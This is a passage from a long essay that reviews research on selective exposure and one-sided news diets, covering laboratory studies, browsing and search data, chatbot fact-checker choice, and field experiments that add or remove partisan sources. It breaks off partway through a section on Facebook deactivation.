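Derek Black's upbringing in a neo-Nazi family was unusual, so his history is a poor guide to how narrowly most people read. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger argued in his theory of cognitive dissonance that people find it unpleasant to have conflicting thoughts. He therefore predicted that once people commit to a belief or a decision, they will look for information that supports it and neglect information that doesn't.

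*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín et al., 2009) describes an early test that supported the prediction that people prefer views they already hold. In 1961 Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then let them choose between speeches arguing for each side. They overwhelmingly chose the speech they agreed with.

But when Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965, they found that experiments contradicted Festinger's prediction as often as they supported it. They accepted that people mostly hear views like their own in daily life, but thought this was largely not by choice. They called it "de facto" selective exposure, and *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* lists education, occupation and social connections among the causes they proposed. For example, a nurse hears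 a lot in favour of vaccination because of where she works, whether or not she would have sought it out.

Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who wants to widen people's reading. If the nurse reads narrowly because of her surroundings, she will probably read an opposing article when someone puts it in front of her, but if she prefers agreement, she will probably skip it.

### Choosing from a list

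Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants, to measure how strongly people prefer information that agrees with them. In a typical study, people state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. The experimenters then show them titles or summaries of articles, half on each side, and record which ones they ask to read. The most common list had two articles on each side.

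On average, people preferred articles that agreed with them (d = 0.36). Given one article that agreed with them and one that didn't, they would choose the agreeing one about 66% of the time. For political topics, the effect was 0.46, which means choosing the agreeing article about 70% of the time. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people were willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

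The average conceals large differences. Some studies varied a condition directly, and these are the effects they found:

| Condition | Preference for agreement when high (d) | When low (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Connection to the person's values | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Unlike commitment, confidence in a belief made people less likely to avoid opposing information. Hart and colleagues had expected this, because people who doubt that they can answer a challenge have more reason to avoid it. The finding is awkward for Millar, who wants laypeople to realise how easily they could be misled about an unfamiliar subject. People who accept that warning may start avoiding disagreement in general, including on questions where experts have no consensus.

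Participants' preference for articles they agreed with reversed when opposing articles were more useful (d = −0.39), such as when participants were about to debate the issue or write an essay for the other side. They then chose the opposing article about two times in three. This result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis.

The number of articles on offer seems to matter too. In an experiment Fischer and colleagues published in 2008, people offered two articles tended to prefer the one that opposed their view (d = −0.39), while people offered ten tended to prefer those that agreed with it (d = 0.46). Across all the studies, the preference for agreement tended to be stronger when the list was longer. Online readers have far more than ten articles to choose from, so studies that use the usual list of four may understate this preference.

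None of this shows whether people were using an agreement filter or a reliability filter. Two experiments by Frey in 1981 help separate them, because they varied whether the information came from an expert or a novice. For a financial decision, for example, the expert might be an economics professor and the novice a 15-year-old student.

| Agreeing information from | Opposing information from | Preference for agreement, first experiment (d) | Second experiment (d) |
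|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Expert | Novice | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Novice | Expert | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Novice | Novice | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Frey's participants showed no preference between an expert who disagreed with them and a novice who agreed, whereas people filtering for reliability would have strongly preferred the expert. The participants also favoured agreement more when both sides had experts than when both had novices. Hart and colleagues think people avoid an opposing argument mainly when it is good enough to threaten them. A reader trying to protect herself from error should instead be most wary of novices.

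Calvert's defence of like-minded sources depends on the chance that such a source will report something unwelcome. It doesn't justify these choices, because participants could usually tell from the title which side an article supported.

### What people read on their own

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, used records of real reading to measure how far American conservatives and liberals visited different news sites in 2009. They scored each site by the percentage of its politically committed visitors who were conservative, then averaged the scores of the sites each person used. The average conservative scored 60.6% and the average liberal 53.1%. The difference, 7.5 points, is the isolation index, which would be 100 if the two groups never used the same site and 0 if their reading were identical.

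An index of 7.5 out of 100 is roughly what the laboratory preference would produce. Suppose there are only two news sites, one for each side, and equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, who all make 64% of their visits to their own side's site. The conservative site's audience is then 64% conservative, and the liberal site's is 36% conservative. A conservative's average score is 0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36, or about 54%, and a liberal's is about 46%, so the index is just under 8.

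The index would also be just under 8 in a very different population, where 28% of readers used only their own side's site and the other 72% split their visits equally. Most people would then have balanced diets, but a large minority would be in a bubble. Because the average is the same in both cases, we need to look at individuals to tell them apart.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that few online news readers had ideologically extreme diets. Someone who read only the New York Times site would have had a more liberal diet than 95% of them, and someone who read only the Fox News site would have had a more conservative diet than 99%. Even visitors to Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site.

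In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), Andrew Guess used browsing records from 2015 and 2016 and also found that most people across the political spectrum had fairly moderate diets. About a quarter of what they read came from mainstream news sites and web portals. The similarity between Democrats' and Republicans' diets can be measured by plotting a curve of each group's diets from left to right and calculating how much the two curves overlap. The overlap was 65% in 2015 and about 50% in 2016, an election year, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science teaching materials.

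A small group of partisans outside the moderate majority produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites. In Princeton Alumni Weekly, Guess put this group at about 10% and insisted that it matters. Heavy traffic gives publishers a reason to produce more of the same, but they can't tell whether the traffic comes from many readers or, as Guess suspects, from a few who keep coming back.

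Websites are only part of an information diet, which also includes friends. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the isolation index for other sources as well:

| Source | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 1.8 |
| Cable television | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Co-workers | 16.8 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

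People choose their friends for many reasons besides politics and have little choice of family, so these figures fit Freedman and Sears's view that much one-sidedness comes from people's surroundings. The figures for personal contacts may be too high, because the survey behind them asked respondents to count only people they were fairly certain were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. Still, someone who reads a balanced mix of newspapers may get most of her one-sided information from friends and family.

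### What Google shows and what people click

Browsing records show which sites people visited but not what else they could have chosen, so researchers also need to know what was on the screen. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked American volunteers to install a browser extension that saved their Google results during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The researchers compared the news sites Google showed the volunteers with the results they clicked and with all the news sites they visited.

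They scored each site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The gaps between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Search results that people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

People's own choices were more partisan than the selection Google offered them. The small partisan gap in what Google showed people came largely from differences in what they searched for and in characteristics such as age. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices, rather than the search engine's algorithm, mainly drive partisan reading. This may not hold for social media feeds, which choose material for people who haven't searched for anything.

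The gap in overall reading is also modest. In 2020 it was about as large as the gap between Fox News and Breitbart, two conservative sites.

Sites with a poor record of accuracy made up about 3% of the average participant's news in 2018 and 2% in 2020, and roughly 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to them. But among strong Democrats in both years, and strong Republicans in 2018, people with more one-sided diets also tended to visit unreliable sites more. The correlations were moderate, between 0.24 and 0.38 in size. They suggest that people who choose sources they agree with often get worse information, perhaps because they are less inclined to check claims they like.

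### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

A reader's diet can become one-sided because she adds articles from her own side or because she drops articles from the other. Suppose she reads four articles a week from each side. If she adds four from her own side, she reads eight and four. If she drops two from the other side, she reads four and two. Two-thirds of her reading now agrees with her either way, but only dropping articles reduces her chance of learning that she is wrong. Most of the measures above would score the two diets alike.

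People seem to add sources they agree with more than they drop sources they disagree with. When browsing news stories, they are drawn to those they expect to agree with more than they are put off by those they expect to disagree with, and they don't tend to abandon a story they have opened because it challenges them. The Limbaugh visitors who also read the New York Times fit this pattern, though they may have read it to find things to be angry about.

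Not reading something is also different from avoiding it. In the Association for Psychological Science podcast interview *Information Avoidance in the Modern Age*, the psychologist Jeremy Foust defines avoidance as an intentional effort not to learn something, as distinct from a lack of interest. Researchers can easily confuse the two. In an example from Hart and colleagues, finding that Nixon's supporters paid less attention than others to damaging news about him wouldn't show that they were avoiding it, because they might have paid less attention to all news.

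### Whether worry about misinformation narrows reading

A few students in Foust's pilot research said they avoid information on social media especially when they think it is wrong. People who worry about being misled could respond like this, by retreating to sources they trust, or they could check claims against a wider range of sources. In *The consequences of misinformation concern on media consumption*, Harris, DeMora and Albarracín (2024) investigated how American Democrats and Republicans respond.

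Researchers first tried to test by experiment whether concern about misinformation affects how narrowly people choose their sources. In a study of 1,020 people, some read an article about the threat of misinformation and others read about an unrelated threat. The misinformation article didn't raise concern, and another attempt with 1,080 people also failed. The researchers therefore had to compare people who were already worried with people who weren't.

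In the study of 1,080 people, Democrats who were more worried expected to use more mainstream and liberal-leaning news in the coming week, and did not expect to cut back on conservative-leaning news. Republicans who were more worried expected to use slightly more mainstream and liberal-leaning news. The link between their worry and their expected use of conservative-leaning news was weak enough to be chance.

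The researchers also gave participants false scores on a test of spotting fake news. They told a random half that they had judged nine out of ten headlines correctly, and the rest that they had judged only two correctly. The scores changed how well people thought they could spot fake news, but showed no sign of changing the link between worry and reading.

The third study surveyed 1,247 people over nine months, from July 2022 to March 2023, about the news sources they actually used. Democrats who were more worried in the first two surveys used more liberal-leaning news and less conservative-leaning news in the last two. For each one-unit rise in worry, the estimates imply about 7% more use of liberal-leaning sources and about 21% less use of conservative-leaning ones. Among Republicans, worry made no detectable difference.

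This is the best evidence here that a protective motive can narrow what people read. Democrats narrowed their reading mainly by dropping sources. They may just have been dropping inaccurate ones, since the conservative sources included Breitbart and One America News. But the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for ratings of source quality, so reliability doesn't seem to explain all of it.

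It is less certain that worry was the cause. The main analysis didn't adjust for what people were already reading, so a Democrat who had always avoided Fox News and always worried about fake news would have contributed to the result without changing her habits. Harris and colleagues found that earlier reading didn't predict later worry, which counts somewhat against this explanation. An experiment would be more convincing, but researchers would need a way to make people worry.

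### Leaving the news altogether

Many people cut down on news without favouring either side. The Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, asks people whether they actively avoid the news. Richter (2026), in *Bad News Overload?*, reports that 42% of respondents across 48 countries now say they sometimes or often do, compared with 29% in 2017.

*Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) lists the main reasons people gave in the 2025 survey for avoiding news. 39% said the news had a bad effect on their mood, 31% felt worn out by the amount of it, 30% said there was too much about war and conflict, and 29% said there was too much about politics. These reasons mostly concern topic and volume, rather than whether the news is true or matches the reader's views. For many people, the alternative to a one-sided diet may be very little news rather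 than a balanced diet.

### Choosing an AI fact-checker

Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in this year's survey, though only 1% of people call AI their main source (MediaPost, 2026). People at the political extremes use chatbots for news more than people in the centre. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-authored the survey, explains in the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that they are also more interested in news. Their higher use therefore isn't a sign that they are looking for agreement.

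*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured selective exposure by asking 293 Americans to choose one of two chatbots to help them check political headlines. The researchers described each bot only by the outlets it would consult, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one, and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

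Liberals look much more selective on those figures, perhaps partly because people thought the left-leaning bot had better sources. That is presumably why 75.4% of moderates chose it too. Compared with moderates, liberals were only 13 points more likely to choose it, while conservatives were about 40 points less likely. Any study that offers people real outlets has this problem, because people may prefer a source for its politics, its reputation or both.

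The choice of bot made little difference to accuracy, because the researchers had told both to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. The left-leaning bot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. The gap in accuracy was smaller for false headlines.

People sort themselves between commercial chatbots too. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analysed nearly 1.7 million fact-checking requests on the social network X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked its rival Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. When both bots rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time.

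Users may be choosing by reputation more than by content. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated chatbots' answers to contentious political questions judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models available by late summer 2025. Grok's fact-checks may lean differently, but Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. A Republican who asked Grok because it seemed friendly could therefore still get an unwelcome answer, and Calvert thought a friendly source worth consulting provided it could give one.

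## Experiments that add or rebalance sources

People who read mostly their own side's news may hold firm beliefs because of what they read, or they may have chosen that news because their beliefs were already firm. Surveys and browsing records can't easily separate these two explanations. Experiments can, because researchers change what a randomly chosen part of a group reads and compare those people with the rest. If a one-sided diet entrenches beliefs, people should hold their views less firmly when they start reading the other side.

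### The fear that opposing evidence strengthens belief

Many psychologists came to expect that reading evidence on both sides would entrench people's beliefs. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students found the study they agreed with more convincing and better conducted, a tendency called biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups said they held their original views more strongly.

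Two people who read the same mixed evidence can move further apart if each discounts the study she dislikes. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and an opponent is 20% sure. Both read one study that supports deterrence and one that opposes it, and each study should shift a reader's odds by a factor of three. Someone who weighed both fairly would end where she began. But suppose each reader gives full weight to the study she likes and lets the other shift her odds by a factor of only 1.5. The supporter's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, then fall to 8:1, which is 89%. The opponent ends at 11%, so the gap between them grows from 60 points to 78.

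All of the supporter's extra confidence comes from the study she liked. If she had read only the opposing study, her confidence would have dropped to 73%. Biased assimilation therefore weakens the effect of opposing evidence without reversing it, so adding an opposing source to her diet should still move her a little towards its conclusion. A backfire effect would mean that the source made her more confident in the view it opposed.

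In a study published in 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a mock news article in which remarks by President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added a correction, and conservatives who read it were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. A common explanation is that people argue against unwelcome messages and so become more committed to their own side.

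Later studies have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing polarised issues where they would expect corrections to backfire. None did, and people generally moved towards the facts even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. The 1979 result is also weakened by its method, because Lord and colleagues asked students how their views had changed. People may report growing more certain even when their answers to the same question, before and after, would show no increase.

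But a correction takes a minute to read, whereas someone who adds an opposing source to her information diet will read it every day, and its writers will often be trying to win an argument with her.

### A month of opponents on Twitter

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, ran an experiment with 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Without telling participants beforehand, they set the account to retweet 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who were invited accepted. The researchers also paid them for weekly quizzes that checked whether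 they were reading the messages.

The main outcome was people's agreement with ten policy statements, scored on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The invited Republicans ended 0.12 points more conservative than uninvited Republicans. The invited Democrats ended 0.02 points more liberal than uninvited Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question about the tweets correctly, the estimate is 0.60 points, but the 0.12 figure is safer. A stricter definition of compliance produces a larger estimate even if the most diligent readers did not move furthest. The method assumes that the account affected only the people who count as compliant, so it divides the whole difference between the groups among them, and a stricter definition leaves fewer of them.

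The study by Bail and colleagues is still the best evidence in these experiments that an opposing source can harden opinions. It doesn't show whether participants learned anything or came to dislike the other party more. The researchers also could not identify the cause. Republicans might have reacted to the arguments, to the political elites making them, or to seeing more politics than usual.

### Subscribing to the other side's outlets

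In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, the economist Ro'ee Levy (2021) used news outlets instead of politicians' messages. (He is not the philosopher Neil Levy, who wrote about laypeople and experts.) He recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and 37,492 of them let him see which pages they followed. He asked one random group to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another to subscribe to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A third group received no request. Nobody paid participants to read the outlets' posts, and Facebook's algorithm determined which ones they saw.

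Half of those he asked subscribed to at least one outlet, and they then visited the outlets' websites more. The news sites visited by subscribers who had been offered liberal outlets and by those offered conservative ones differed in average slant about as much as the news diets of New York and South Carolina do. Many people will therefore read opposing news when it is in front of them, as Freedman and Sears would have predicted. But the algorithm was less likely to show people posts from an outlet they had subscribed to if it opposed their views.

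About two months later, the slant of the outlets had had no detectable effect on people's opinions on the issues in the news. It did affect hostility. Political scientists call this affective polarisation and often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100 degrees. In the 2019 draft, Ro'ee Levy reports that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other was about 1 degree smaller among those who subscribed to opposing outlets than among those who subscribed to like-minded ones. In the United States, the same gap had grown by 3.8 degrees between 1996 and 2016.

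One degree is a small difference, and because the comparison is between opposing and like-minded news, part of it could come from like-minded news making people more hostile. Either way, the two diets had different effects, which is what matters to someone choosing between them.

To explain why feelings changed but opinions didn't, Ro'ee Levy suggests that people learned why their opponents think as they do. In his model, an opinion is a weighted average of several beliefs, and the parties weight them differently. Suppose a gun owner scores a proposed law at −8 for its effect on liberty and +2 for its effect on safety. She gives liberty 90% of the weight, so her overall score is −7. The other party gives safety 90% of the weight. With her scores for the two effects, that party would rate the law +1 overall, but it rates the law +6, which seems unreasonable to her.

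Now she reads that the law would save more lives than she thought, and she raises its safety score to +6. Her own opinion barely changes, from −7 to −6.6. But she now calculates that the other party should score the law at +4.6, close to the score it actually gives. She still opposes the law, but she has less reason to think its supporters are foolish.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla gave people much more exposure to opposing media by having regular Fox News viewers watch CNN for a month. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), 92% of the participants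 called themselves Republicans, and on average they watched 14 hours of Fox a week.

All 763 participants had said they were willing to watch CNN for pay. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the researchers offered 304 of them $15 an hour and the other 459 nothing. The paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020, and had to pass quizzes on the programmes to be paid. They answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

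Three days after the payments stopped, the CNN group was less likely than the other group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies. Its members were also 13 points less likely to expect that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won, and 11 points less likely to say that it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters than the coronavirus.

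The attitudes of Fox News viewers who switched to CNN changed less. They rated Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer and were more supportive of postal voting. But Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that their attitudes to race, policing and climate change were largely unchanged. Broockman and Kalla also saw no effect on how people voted. Hostility towards the other party didn't fall either, according to a summary by Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, who later ran a longer experiment in Türkiye.

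These viewers believed much of what CNN reported but kept their low opinion of it. They had heard Trump attack CNN for years, so they should have been a good example of an echo chamber. People can evidently learn from a source without coming to trust it. Republicans' view of an outlet was also hard to change in *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), where a week of news from the other side made Democrats less convinced that Fox News was unfair but had no such effect on Republicans' view of MSNBC. But the Fox viewers in the CNN experiment had volunteered for the work, and the most distrustful may have turned it down.

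Broockman and Kalla think the viewers changed their minds because each network leaves out facts that hurt its own side. Worsnip advises reading both sides because of this kind of omission. Fox said little about Trump's failures in the pandemic. CNN said little about the agreements his administration had brokered between Israel and two Arab states, which Fox covered about fifteen times as much. Participants who replaced Fox with CNN therefore missed a different set of facts, and they learned less of what Fox was reporting. The experiment doesn't show how well informed they would have been if they had watched both.

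### Changing a homepage or a feed

Most people won't watch six hours of an opposing channel each week, so other researchers tried smaller changes. In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues studied 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. They asked a third of them to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month, and another third to do the same with the left-leaning HuffPost. They assigned the sites at random, so some people got news from their own side and others from the opposing side.

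In the first week, the Fox group spent about two extra minutes a day on the Fox site, and the HuffPost group spent about 50 extra seconds a day on HuffPost, according to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust*. These increases were small, but noticeable for people who had been spending less than 34 minutes a week on news sites. The extra visits lasted at least eight weeks.

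Participants briefly became better informed about recent events and better at telling real events from invented ones. Their opinions and their feelings about the parties hardly changed. The HuffPost group became more liberal on immigration, but the researchers tested many outcomes, so this could have been due to chance. If none of 20 unrelated outcomes has changed, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of significance. After adjusting for the number of tests, Guess and colleagues found little evidence of any direct effect on opinion.

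Trust in the mainstream press was the exception. It fell somewhat in both groups, and the drop was still detectable up to a year later. A reader who adds a partisan source may therefore believe her other sources less, which could begin to turn a bubble into an echo chamber.

Nyhan, whose early work had raised the fear of backfire, later led a test of the social media feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw on Facebook from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from people and pages on the other political side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources.

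For three months around the 2020 election, they pushed like-minded content down the feeds of a random part of 23,377 consenting users. The average shares of what each group saw were:

| Source of content | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Much of what replaced the like-minded posts was therefore neutral. People also clicked on, liked or shared a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

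The researchers measured eight main outcomes after the election, including hostility to the other party, the extremity of people's views, and beliefs about election misconduct that suited their own side. Seven differences were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, a slight move towards candidates who matched people's ideology, was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. None of the 272 subgroup comparisons showed a reliable effect, including those for people whose feeds had been the most one-sided.

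This is strong evidence that a like-minded Facebook feed did little to keep people's political views from changing from month to month, but weaker evidence about one-sided diets as a whole. Only about 7% of the median user's feed was political. People with the altered feed saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, so if those posts were typical, they lost only three or four political ones. They could still hear their own side from friends and television. The experiment also can't show how years of like-minded posts had affected people's views before it began.

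### News that readers had been missing

In the American experiments, people could already see the other side's news whenever they wanted. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied 1,800 university students in Beijing, who could not easily read many foreign news sites because the government blocks them. They gave some of the students free tools to get around the censorship for 18 months.

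Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students with newsletters about foreign sites and quizzes that paid small rewards. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of those who had newly gained access paid to keep it.

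The students spent only 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of The New York Times, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. Yet they learned about events that domestic media had censored, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. They became more pessimistic about China's economy, trusted the government about 21% less than students without such exposure, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang ranked students by their combined answers on all these subjects, and access together with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

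The students seem to have avoided foreign news because they underestimated it and nobody had given them a reason to look. After reading it for a while, they trusted it more and were willing to pay more for it. They hadn't avoided it for fear that it would change their minds, which was why Peirce's friend asked him not to read a newspaper.

A more recent experiment took place in Türkiye, where the ruling party, the AKP, controls most of the large news outlets but opposition outlets survive. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, recruited 4,720 people and assigned most participants in the treatment groups to an outlet from the opposing political side. For seven months, they followed the outlet on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app, and could win money in monthly quizzes. They read the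 outlet more, and were still doing so a year after the rewards ended.

Government supporters who read opposition outlets liked the AKP 0.14 points less on a five-point scale and were 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for it. Opponents who read pro-government outlets liked it 0.19 points more and were 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it. A year later, only the effect of the pro-government outlets on party attitudes remained. Hostility between the camps fell in the first four months, but that improvement had disappeared by the end of the seventh.

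Moving towards the other side helps a reader who wants true beliefs only if the other side has something true to add, though researchers often treat such movement as a success because it reduces polarisation. In Bowles and colleagues' experiment in Turkey, readers of pro-government outlets rated the government's performance more highly and became more satisfied with Turkish democracy. Among people with weaker party loyalties, support for democratic principles fell. The team suggests that the outlets persuaded people partly by covering a wider range of subjects and printing some stories critical of the government. Filtering out those outlets might have protected a reader from skilful persuasion, but the experiment didn't test whether it would have made her beliefs more accurate.

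In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) measured accuracy more directly. They had 3,395 people in France and Germany follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications switched on. Some followed news organisations, while a control group followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The people who followed the news knew more about current affairs, held more accurate beliefs and trusted the news more. The news accounts were not chosen to oppose participants' views, so the study shows the value of reading more from professional outlets but doesn't show whether hearing the other side helps.

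*News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (2025) is presented as a replication in the same two countries, but its survey also has exactly 3,395 participants. They are probably the same people, in which case the paper adds little independent evidence.

Magdalena Wojcieszak suggests in UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* that encouraging people to see verified news could do more good than reducing the junk they see. She may be right, but the experiment didn't test this because no group saw less junk. It does show that readers can become more accurate without cutting anything out.

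### Why the results differ

The experiments changed very different things, and their effects on knowledge, opinion and hostility did not follow the same pattern. A dash marks an outcome that was not among the main results.

| What changed | Knowledge or factual belief | Political opinions | Hostility to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing Twitter account, 1 month | – | Republicans more conservative | – |
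| Opposing outlets on Facebook, 2 months | – | No detectable change | Slightly lower than with like-minded outlets |
| CNN for Fox viewers, 4 weeks | Large changes | Small changes on some topics | No reduction |
| Partisan homepage, 1 month | Short-lived gain | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Fewer like-minded posts, 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
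| Uncensored internet with encouragement, 18 months | Large gains | More critical of government | – |
| Opposing outlets in Türkiye, 7 months | – | Moved towards the outlet's side | Lower at first, then no change |
| News accounts, 2 weeks | Gains | – | – |

One-sided information diets seem to do the most harm to people's knowledge of particular events. There is much less evidence that they entrench policy opinions or hostility, at least over the few months that most researchers can study.

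How much people read or watched explains some of the pattern. The Fox viewers watched more than 20 hours of CNN, while the Facebook users lost a few political posts a day. But the students in Beijing changed a great deal with only a few minutes of exposure a week, so it must also matter how much of the material was new to them. American conservatives know roughly what liberals think about immigration, so hearing it again tells them little. But they may not know how the country's infection rate compares with other countries' if their own channel hasn't reported it.

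Tone may explain why only the Twitter experiment ended with people further apart. Its account passed on messages from politicians and activists, who are usually trying to beat the other side, whereas most of the other experiments used news outlets. The Fox viewers were strongly conservative too, and they moved towards CNN on several subjects, so opposing sources don't generally backfire with Republicans. But the two experiments also differed in platform, year, payment and the outcomes they measured. Testing the explanation properly would require giving similar people the same facts in hostile and neutral language, which none of these experiments did.

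The length of an experiment could also matter. In Türkiye, opponents of the government who read its outlets reported somewhat more negative attitudes towards the AKP after four months, but more positive ones after seven. If people sometimes react against a new source before they start to learn from it, a one-month experiment would measure only the reaction.

Small changes in settled views are harder to interpret because they can be reasonable. Suppose a month of opposing news should shift a reader's odds by a factor of three. An undecided reader should go from 50% to 25% confidence, but one who was 99% sure should drop only to 97%. A survey might miss the second change, and its small size wouldn't mean the reader was entrenched. To show entrenchment, researchers would need to know how strong the new evidence was and whether the reader had good grounds for being 99% sure, and in policy disputes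 they rarely know either.

Committed partisans may also change their views less because they read less of what researchers assign them. In Türkiye, the effects were somewhat smaller among people with stronger party loyalties, but Bowles and colleagues estimate that opposing news persuaded strong and weak partisans by similar amounts when they read it. This estimate is only suggestive because the experiment randomised which outlet people were offered, not how much of it they read.

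How long an experiment's effects last depends partly on whether people keep following the new sources. Within two months, most of the Fox viewers had given up CNN and gone back to their old opinions. One explanation is that Fox's coverage had been maintaining those opinions before the experiment and did so again afterward, which would be good evidence that a one-sided diet entrenches beliefs. Another is that people forgot what they had seen on CNN. A group that stopped watching CNN without returning to Fox would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't have one.

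According to CJR, Kalla said on CNN that viewers "don't want to engage in that hard work" of watching both sides. But the students in Beijing and the participants in Türkiye kept using their new sources without rewards, perhaps because these gave them something their old ones hadn't. In France and Germany, just over half of the participants said they would keep following the news accounts, though some may not have followed through.

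## Experiments that remove sources

Most people who go on an information diet cut things out. Fox viewers learned things from CNN that Fox had left out, so dropping a source could leave a reader less informed. But by Millar's argument, a reader who meets fewer false claims should also believe fewer of them. Researchers have tested both predictions by taking away a whole platform or by removing only certain posts or accounts.

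### Leaving Facebook

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 19,857 Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and 15,585 who used Instagram that much. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Over the remaining five weeks, between 15% and 20% of those offered $150 used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of those offered $25. The researchers adjusted for these lapses, so their figures estimate the effect of not using the platform at all.

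Few people who left Facebook replaced it with news. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those with access to Facebook spent about 43 minutes a day on its app. Those who left spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social media apps, 2 more on Instagram and only 1 more on news apps. They spent the rest of the time on other apps and on activities that the researchers didn't observe. People who left also reported getting political information about 25 times a week, compared with the usual 26.

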